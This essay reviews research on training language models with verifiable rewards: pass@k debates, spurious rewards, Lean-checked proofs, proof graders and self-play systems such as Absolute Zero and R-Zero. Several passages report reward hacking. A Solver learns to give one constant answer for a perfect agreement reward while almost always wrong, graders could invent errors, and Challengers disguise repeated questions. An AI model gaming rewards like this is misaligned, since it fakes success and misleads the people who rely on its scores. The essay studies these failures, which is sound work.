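Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of maths questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

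A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving problem A and a 2% chance of solving problem B. Training raises its chance on A to 60% and lowers its chance on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 30%. With 128 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model will never solve B.

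Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. In a small sample of problems, the base model also gave high probability to the answers that the trained model wrote. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the reasoning of R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

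One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses, and that pass@k cannot distinguish between the two. This is a fair criticism, but lucky guesses probably do not explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school-level maths questions, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

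More direct evidence of new ability comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, which hid the gain in the total. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. The paper overstates its case by describing the newly solved problems as completely beyond the base model's reach, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. The rise in pass@256 is harder to explain by chance.

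By late 2026 the two sides had moved closer but still disagreed. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves performance on easy problems. Learning from hard problems can expand the range a model solves, but it causes forgetting on easy ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separate treatment for keeping rare solutions, making known ones reliable and discovering new ones, because a single reward for correctness does not distinguish between these aims. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) still holds that training changes what a model writes but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

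The evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR mainly makes models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and can sometimes add new ones, especially if developers aim for them. But this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. We don't know how far the findings apply to the largest models.

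Greater reliability is very useful even if the model learns no new solutions. A correct answer among 128 attempts helps only someone who can pick it out, and outside training there is often no reference answer to compare it with. A model that is right the first time saves its user from having to pick out the correct answer, so RLVR can reduce the need for human judgement in both training and use.

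### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) complicated the dispute. It replaced the verifier with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The main model tested, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics and scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding attempts at random added 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label added 24.1. Training on a single problem with its correct answer added 26.0.

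Llama and OLMo models gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse, so the result does not show that reference answers are generally dispensable. The effect was also weaker on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, note that spurious and self-generated rewards have not shown promising results on hard contests.

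Clipping may be part of the explanation. If the algorithm ignores any gain from raising a fragment's probability by more than a fifth, a fragment with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, after which further rewards have no effect but penalties still do. A fragment with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the limit, since no probability exceeds 1. Updates will therefore tend to favour what the model already does often, even if rewards are random. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's useful habit of reasoning by writing computer code without running it. The share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

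That habit cannot account for the full gain. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. If those rates had stayed the same, switching entirely to code would have added only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

Memorised test questions may account for some of the remainder. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when researchers showed it the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore attributes the gains to shortcuts that activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) puts more weight on clipping, which reduces randomness in the model's output. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt also matters. Training models with random rewards on strings of meaningless text produced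 sharply different results depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these, are measured from a poor baseline. They argue that training should at least do better than giving the original model a few worked examples in its prompt.

Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but the practical lesson is fairly clear. Almost any reward can bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses. Improving the model on unfamiliar problems requires a reward that carries information about whether its answers are correct. In these maths experiments, that information came from reference answers.

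### The price of more training

RLVR may also be limited by computing power, a constraint that has little to do with people. Charts that OpenAI released for its early reasoning models suggest that using 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%, while using 100 times as much for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times as much computing power.

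RLVR is inefficient because a model may write thousands of fragments of text to earn one mark, whereas in pretraining it learns something from every fragment. Developers could overlook this while reinforcement learning used very little computing power. If it takes 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total for the whole training run. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached that point in July 2025. Critics concluded that the gains that took little computing power were nearly over, and that further progress would come mostly from letting models reason for longer, which takes more computing power with every use.

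The calculation relies on a few charts, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from some of their axes. It also assumes that methods stay the same, though a better algorithm or better-chosen problems would yield more from the same computing power. Leading models continued to improve quickly at maths and code during 2026, which does not fit a general stall, but developers seldom disclose how much of the improvement came from RLVR. If the critics are right about how much computing power RLVR needs, then computing power is the bottleneck, which would give leverage to the companies and governments that control chips and data centres rather than to raters.

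### Maths and code without human judges

Models can now become more accurate at maths problems with definite answers, and at programming tasks with adequate tests, without a person evaluating their output. Guo and colleagues say that the key to a model's reasoning potential lies in hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, "not in large-scale human annotation". Their results support this for contest problems, but less well for everyday software work, where R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek's earlier model. DeepSeek attributes this to slow tests, which made large-scale reinforcement learning impractical, rather than to a shortage of human judges. A program can also pass every test and still be hard to read and maintain.

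The people who supplied the remaining inputs have little power to withhold them. Exam questions, contest problems and bug reports are already public, and people wrote them for other purposes. DeepSeek has also released R1-Zero and described its method, so another developer can start from there. Whoever selects the problems and writes the reward rules holds most of the power to redirect the training. For R1-Zero that was DeepSeek, and its rules rewarded correctness and format regardless of whether an answer was harmful.

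New problems are a more promising source of leverage. A question that a model always answers correctly gives GRPO no training signal, so fewer of the existing problems remain useful as the model improves. Developers then need harder problems with trustworthy answers. As long as models cannot produce such problems themselves, experts can charge for writing them and could refuse to do so.

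## Training against a proof checker

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it had no easy way to check them. A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, and one bad step can make it invalid. Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which can take months for a long one. A computer can check it instead if a person or a model first writes the proof in a language with exact rules.

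### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are both written as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms and theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check is mechanical, so everyone who runs it gets the same result, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

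A proof in Lean usually consists of commands called tactics, each of which turns a goal into simpler goals. Suppose the goal is to show that 0 + 1 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n. The induction tactic replaces this with two goals. One is the case n = 0, which says that 0 = 0. The other assumes the formula for n and asks for it at n + 1:

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

Ordinary algebra settles both, and when no goals remain the proof is complete.

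Proof checkers can handle very long proofs. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement bearing on how prime numbers are distributed. The Lean version is 17.4 million lines long, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At one line a second, day and night, a person would need about 200 days to read it.

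The software around the kernel can still have faults. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that a program they used to connect their theorem-proving system to Lean accepted some invalid proofs. They corrected the fault and rechecked every proof the system had found, each as a separate Lean file. Programmers had to make the fix, but it didn't require anyone to judge the mathematics.

### AlphaProof's training loop

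Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a system that combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, the company's game-playing program. The company described AlphaProof in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

The training needed many problems written in Lean, but people had written very few. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned one of its Gemini models to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that the model turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

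Some of those translations must have been wrong, but this probably did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem. It tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean's result is correct for the statement as written, even if that statement differs from the original problem.

AlphaProof then searched for proofs. Kripner and Straka explain how this search works, and NanoProof follows it closely. The model proposes several tactics for the open goals. Lean runs them at once, and the system discards any that are invalid. The model also estimates how far each remaining goal is from a proof, so the search can concentrate on promising branches. If a tactic splits a goal in two, as induction does, the system can work on each part separately, but it has to prove both.

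In NanoProof, the reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the number of tactics along its longest branch. For example, a proof that starts with induction, then uses two tactics for one case and three for the other, has six tactics in all but only four on its longest branch, so it earns −4. A proof that used six tactics in sequence, without branching, would earn −6. The system therefore learns to find short proofs and to break problems into independent parts.

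The model trains on its successful proofs, which makes it better at proposing tactics and lets it prove harder statements. NanoProof picks a problem less often if it reliably proves it or has never proved it. It therefore spends most of its effort on problems it proves only some of the time, where it has the most to learn.

For problems beyond that edge, AlphaProof generated variations of the problem and trained on its proofs of those until it could solve the original. It did this during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Experts did not have to write the variations, which could be special cases of the problem or the same question under a stronger assumption.

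AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at silver-medal level, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Two eminent mathematicians marked the solutions, but their marks were not used in training.

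Provers have since improved a great deal. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (April 2026) lists two systems that solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard undergraduate contest, with proofs in Lean.

People contributed to this training mainly through what they had already written, including the million problems and Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which contains more than 255,000 proofs. Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaProof would have been impossible without the people who built Lean and Mathlib. Those people could stop contributing, but Mathlib is public and developers already have it. Two researchers built NanoProof from open resources with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. With up to 16 attempts per problem, it proved 50.8% of a standard set of contest and undergraduate problems. NanoProof is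 far behind the best provers, but it shows that no single supplier controls the method.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematics is not written in Lean, and a model that can prove things only in Lean is of limited use to someone who wants an explanation. DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs in ordinary language, using a model to grade them. The grader was itself trained on human marks at first, but the later stages of its training did not use them (Shao, Luo et al., 2025).

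They collected 17,503 contest problems that asked for proofs and had an earlier model attempt them. Mathematical experts marked a sample of the attempts using a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a model to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's mark. Its reward, provided it kept to the required format, was

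1 − |predicted mark − expert's mark|.

A grader that gave a flawed proof the right mark would still earn the full reward if the error it described did not exist. The researchers had experts mark the grader's reports as well, and used those marks to train a second grader to check whether the reported errors were real and whether they justified the mark. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score, so a correct mark supported by an invented error could earn nothing.

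After this change, the average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks were no less accurate. But the second grader gave those quality scores, so they partly measure how well the first grader had learned to get high scores from it.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. The proof's mark counted for 0.76 of the model's reward and the quality of its self-assessment for 0.24. A worthless proof that the model called perfect earned nothing. The same proof with an accurate description of its faults earned 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. This rewarded the model for finding and correcting its own mistakes before finishing.

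As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and marking took longer. DeepSeek first had the grader produce several reports on each proof to help the experts. It then noticed that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and that the second grader could also do the checking. In the automatic procedure, the first grader examined each proof many times, and the second voted on whether the errors it reported were real. If the votes confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If the first grader found no real error in any examination, the proof received 1. The researchers could discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

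In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. DeepSeek's quality checks showed that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' marks.

Repetition makes the procedure more reliable. If the grader detects an error only one time in ten, at least one of 64 independent checks will almost certainly catch it. But repetition doesn't help with errors that the grader never detects. Lean doesn't have this limitation, because it checks every step of a proof against fixed rules.

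Even so, the graders were good enough to train a strong model. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human contestant scored 90, and it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Experts marked the final proofs.

DeepSeek's method depended on experts more than AlphaProof's did, because it needed their scores to begin as it did. But the training could have continued without them in the last two rounds.

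### What people did in the proofs of late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. They also differ only in their plus and minus signs for larger tables. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent that use only addition and multiplication.

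Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, gives Anthropic's result. For a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)),

where c is some positive constant. A polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 · log n) if the logarithm is to base 2, and the exponent in Anthropic's bound eventually overtakes 5 · log n, or any other multiple of log n. No polynomial number of operations is therefore enough. OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

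People had little to do with Anthropic's proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's account that an internal version of Claude discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Valiant had posed the conjecture decades earlier, and Anthropic released the proof before any mathematician had checked it.

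A human mathematician had a larger part in the result that Google DeepMind released on December 2, a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture concerns number systems in which some numbers can be fully broken down into factors in more than one way. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 breaks into primes only as 2 × 3. If the system also includes √−5, then 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Each system has a class group, which measures how far the system departs from unique factorisation. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted statistical patterns in these groups, including the average size of a certain part of them for each odd prime. Mathematicians had settled the case of the prime 3 in 1971. DeepMind's system proved that for the prime 5, the average across the systems known as imaginary quadratic fields is exactly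 2, as predicted.

The system, Cogentic, is a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the agents made the discovery and developed it under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. In *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 names Pagano as the only human collaborator and says Cogentic also translated the main theorems and their proofs into Lean.

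In another result from November, people contributed mainly after the discovery. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three authors verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

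It is unclear from these cases how much Pagano's guidance mattered, or whether Cogentic would have succeeded without it. But the proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that a model can sometimes get from an old question to a checked answer with hardly any help.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Lean establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. It cannot establish that the formal statement says what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, shows how small the difference can be. It holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless translation might read:

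For every even n > 2 there are numbers p and q such that, **if** p and q are prime, then p + q = n.

This is trivially true, because p and q can both be 4. Since 4 is not prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would correctly accept this proof for every n, although the proof doesn't show that any n is a sum of two primes. The correct version requires that p and q are prime **and** that p + q = n.

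Errors can also go unnoticed in definitions. The theorem about the permanent concerns calculations that may reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the Lean definition left out reuse, it would describe a weaker kind of calculation. A proof that the permanent is hard for that weaker kind could be valid without settling Valiant's conjecture.

*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's proof and concludes that people must compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper. This is far less work than checking the proof, because they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, not the thousands of intermediate steps that the 73,000 lines may contain.

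People also do a smaller share of this work now. In 2024 they wrote the formal versions of the Olympiad problems, but in 2026 Claude and Cogentic wrote their own, leaving people to compare them with the papers. Outsiders can do that only if the developer publishes the code. DeepMind had not done so as of December 3, as Radar Digital noted, so only DeepMind could make the comparison then.

Accurate translation of problems into formal statements matters much less for training than for finding out whether a particular conjecture is true, as AlphaProof's millions of automatic translations suggest. If people stopped checking the formal statements against the originals, mathematicians would have less reason to trust the results, but the models could keep getting better at proving things.

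### Proofs that people have yet to understand

A correct proof can still take mathematicians a lot of work to understand. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share a quantum state must win many copies of a game at once. A stronger version remained open until OpenAI produced a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. He found OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque".

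Kripner and Straka expect human verification to become the bottleneck to innovation as AI produces more proofs and code, and they see formal checking as the way around it. Mathematicians would no longer have to decide whether a proof is correct, but they would not learn from the check why the theorem is true or which ideas in the proof might be useful elsewhere, so understanding would remain scarce.

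Mathematicians could decline to study or explain what the models prove, and journals and conferences could refuse papers that no human author understands. Either refusal would slow the spread of new ideas among people and might leave them less able to choose good problems. But a company could still prove more theorems and train on the proofs. Once Lean has checked a theorem, a model can use it as a step in the next proof, whether or not anyone has understood it.

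## Models that set their own tasks

R1-Zero and AlphaProof learned without human judges, but people had written most of the problems their training drew on. Experts who can write harder problems lose their leverage if a model can set its own. Game-playing programs were already doing something like this in 2017.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) wanted to train a program without human games, because for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. Its next program, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began with random moves. After three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

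Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move, along with a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program simulates 800 continuations, concentrating on promising ones, and then favours the moves it has explored most. The same network plays both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, and training reduces the quantity

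(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a),

plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Here z is the result, v the network's forecast, p(a) the probability it gave to move a before the search, and π(a) the share of the search that went to that move.

Suppose the network forecast 0.2 in a position and went on to win. The first part is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the forecast for similar positions. If the network gave a move a 10% chance but 60% of the search went to that move, training on the second part raises the 10% towards 60%. The next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves. The opponent improves at the same rate, so it never becomes too weak to learn from.

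AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Generating the training games took 5,000 specialised chips, so the method replaced human expertise partly with computing power.

People still designed much of AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues gave it perfect knowledge of the rules and a network structure that matched the grid of the board. They set the amount of random exploration according to the typical number of legal moves, and they counted overlong games of chess and shogi as draws. None of this required anyone to judge whether a move was good, but the designers could have changed what the program learned by scoring games differently. If a draw had counted as a loss, for instance, AlphaZero would presumably have learned to take more risks.

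A language model learning to reason lacks the well-matched opponent and error-free judging that the rules of chess provide, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both set programming exercises and solve them. The judge was an interpreter for Python, a common programming language. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 2, 3] gives 12. The model can practise on this in three ways:

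- **Deduction:** it sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output, 12.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input. [6] is as good as [1, 2, 3], because Python only checks that the program turns it into 12.
- **Induction:** it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Half of the pairs stay hidden until the check, so a program that merely lists the visible pairs will fail.

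For deduction and abduction, the model looks at a few earlier exercises and writes a new program with an input. The system runs the program twice in Python and discards the exercise if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the reference answer, so nobody has to work it out. For induction, the model takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it. The model then tries to solve the exercises, Python checks its answers, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write exercises and to solve them.

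The reward for setting an exercise depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

If the model attempts each exercise eight times, an exercise that it solves once earns a reward of 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. An exercise that it always or never solves earns nothing, since neither would teach it much. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to exercises that the model can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours moderate difficulty.

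The researchers started the process with a single exercise, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say that even this was unnecessary. They tested the method on several small models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for code. That model's average score on coding tests rose from 56.6 to 61.6. On maths tests it rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. The average of the two new scores, 50.4, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

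That lead depends on combining the maths and coding scores. Three of the models trained on human-written maths problems did better at maths, scoring between 41.6 and 45.8, and in coding the lead over the best rival was only 0.3 points. Larger models gained more, with the improvement rising from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from human-written problems. Some of Qwen's improvement may therefore reflect ability it already had, which almost any training would have brought out, as random rewards did for its maths-specialised relative.

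Since the model picks its own exercises, people can no longer steer it by choosing the problems. They can still limit what it may write, as Zhao and colleagues did by forbidding certain packages. The researchers also noticed that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they described as an "uh-oh moment", and they called for work on training that takes safety into account.

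### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

Python can run a program, but it cannot directly check the answer to a maths problem written in words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its reference answers from the model itself. It starts with two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the reference answer. The two copies take turns to train, both with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

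The Challenger's reward for a question is

1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the share of the Solver's attempts that give the most common answer. If seven attempts out of ten agree, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. It reaches 1 when exactly half agree and falls to 0 when all do. The Challenger also pays a penalty for a question that resembles others in the same batch.

With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, gained 6.49 points on maths tests and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. The method used no human questions or answers, and no program that could determine the right answers.

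The weakness is that p measures agreement, not correctness. If all the wrong attempts at a question make the same mistake and the Solver is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time. If the Solver is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%, so voting does worse than a single attempt. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions that split the Solver's attempts, and the vote is least reliable on those questions.

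The reference answers should therefore become less accurate if the questions get harder each round, and there is evidence that the questions do. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) sampled questions from each round of a modified version of R-Zero and had OpenAI's GPT-4o supply the correct answers. The untrained base model got 47.5% of the first round's questions right and 39% of the fifth's. A wrong majority answer is also the damaging kind of error, because it matches the model's own mistakes.

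### Recurring problems in new words

When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, its early gains shrank. The 4-billion-parameter model's average maths score rose from 42.6 to a peak of 49.1 after the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. An 8-billion-parameter model kept more of its gain, rising from 49.2 to 54.7 before slipping to 53.1. The runs were short, with only 20 training steps per round for the two copies combined.

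Li and colleagues blame repetition that the Challenger's penalty fails to detect. The penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the Challenger can reuse questions from earlier rounds or give an old problem a new story. One problem might ask how many rabbits there are in a group of ten chickens and rabbits with 28 legs in total. Another might ask how many cars there are in a group of ten cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels in total. The problems share few words, but both come down to the equations x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28. When GPT-4o compared R-Zero's new questions with the most similar earlier ones, it classified 71% as repeats at first and 84% later, while the repetition penalty fell.

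To remedy this, the system keeps a memory of all earlier questions and penalises new ones that are too similar to any of them or to the collection as a whole. To compare questions by more than their wording, another model translates each one into a short program that solves it, and the system compares the programs. The Solver also practises on some old questions so that it does not forget how to answer them. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds, when it scored 52.6. It scored 49.6 without the memory penalty and the old questions, and 50.5 without the program comparison.

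This method doesn't require a person to write or inspect questions, but it does rely on two extra models. The fix is also only partial. GPT-4o still classified 53% of the later questions in the improved system as repeats, and five rounds are too few to tell whether the system prevents the decline or only delays it.

### Does each round add anything to learn?

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that writing questions, solving them and checking the answers all rework information the model already absorbed in pretraining. The process can keep improving the model only if every round produces data with more for it to learn.

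To make "more to learn" precise, they separate patterns from noise. A million zeros contain almost nothing to learn. A million coin tosses are completely unpredictable, but they also contain nothing to learn. A million moves by strong chess players contain patterns that take effort to acquire and then help to predict the next move. For data X, the researchers look for the predictor P that minimises

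|P| + E[log(1 / P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the predictor's own description and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record what it fails to predict. The length of the best predictor is the learnable information. It depends on the learner, because a pattern too complex for a small model looks like noise to it. In practice, the researchers train a model on the data and add up how much cheaper each fragment of text becomes to predict. A fragment that costs 5 bits at first and 2 bits after training contributes 3.

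Liu, Qi and colleagues measured learnable information over nine rounds of Absolute Zero's method with a 3-billion-parameter model. The Solver's reward on abduction exercises climbed from 0.15 to 0.94, but the learnable information ended where it began. It started at about 49,000 bits, rose to 183,000 in the eighth round and fell back to 49,000 in the ninth. They describe the rewards as generally rising, but the reward for setting abduction exercises fell throughout, perhaps because the exercises had become too easy to earn much.

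A rising reward is thus poor evidence that self-play is still teaching a model anything. The measurements themselves are less convincing, because the estimate for all three kinds of exercise jumps between a low level and a high one instead of moving gradually. Some of that movement may come from how the researchers estimate it. They concede that the measure is new, has had little validation and cannot replace tests of accuracy.

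They propose that the question-writer and the checker improve along with the Solver, that the model get more parameters or more time to reason as the data become richer, and that the system look for information outside itself. People would have to build such a system, but they wouldn't have to judge its output. The outside information could come from documents that people wrote or from an interactive environment. *Dr. Zero* (2026), for example, trains agents to answer questions by searching for information, and reports that these self-taught agents match or exceed strong ones that learned from human-curated questions and answers. *LongZero* (2026) lists other extensions of the idea to games and to agents.

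AlphaZero shows that a closed system can improve a great deal if it has a reliable way to judge its results. It had no outside information beyond the rules, and its network stayed the same size. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but working out what they imply takes enormous computation, and the network stored the results. Self-play in language models may therefore stall because of how researchers select and check the tasks, rather than because a model has nothing left to learn from itself.

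### Filtering the tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Survive or Collapse* by separating the filter that selects exercises for the training set from the reward for solving them, which usually go together. They used the deduction exercises from Absolute Zero and a model with 4 billion parameters.

The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The researchers switched the filter off in some runs. They also varied the Solver's reward, which in some runs depended on whether the answer matched the output Python had computed. In others the reward was the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 0.75 whether or not it was right. They repeated the experiment in a miniature language of 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

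| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy in Python (14% at the start) | Accuracy in the miniature language (about 53% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Matching the computed output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreeing with its other attempts | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Matching the computed output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreeing with its other attempts | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the Solver learned almost as much from rewards for agreement as from rewards for right answers. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse in Python. When rewarded for agreement, the model learned to give the same answer every time, which was the easiest way to get a perfect score. Within about 200 steps, it was receiving nearly the full reward while getting almost everything wrong.

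Rewards for matching the computed output failed for another reason. Python may list the members of a set in a different order each time it runs a program, so some programs have no single correct output. Without the filter, such programs came to dominate the training set, and the comparison with Python's output was no longer a useful training signal. This could not happen in the miniature language, where models with this reward stayed near their starting level.

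The filter had to be strict. When Pu and colleagues let in 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the Solver's reward for agreement and its real accuracy on the training exercises rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its score on a separate test barely changed. When they let in 40%, the test score fell to 0.4%. A developer who watched only the test scores might have missed the widening gap that gave an early warning.

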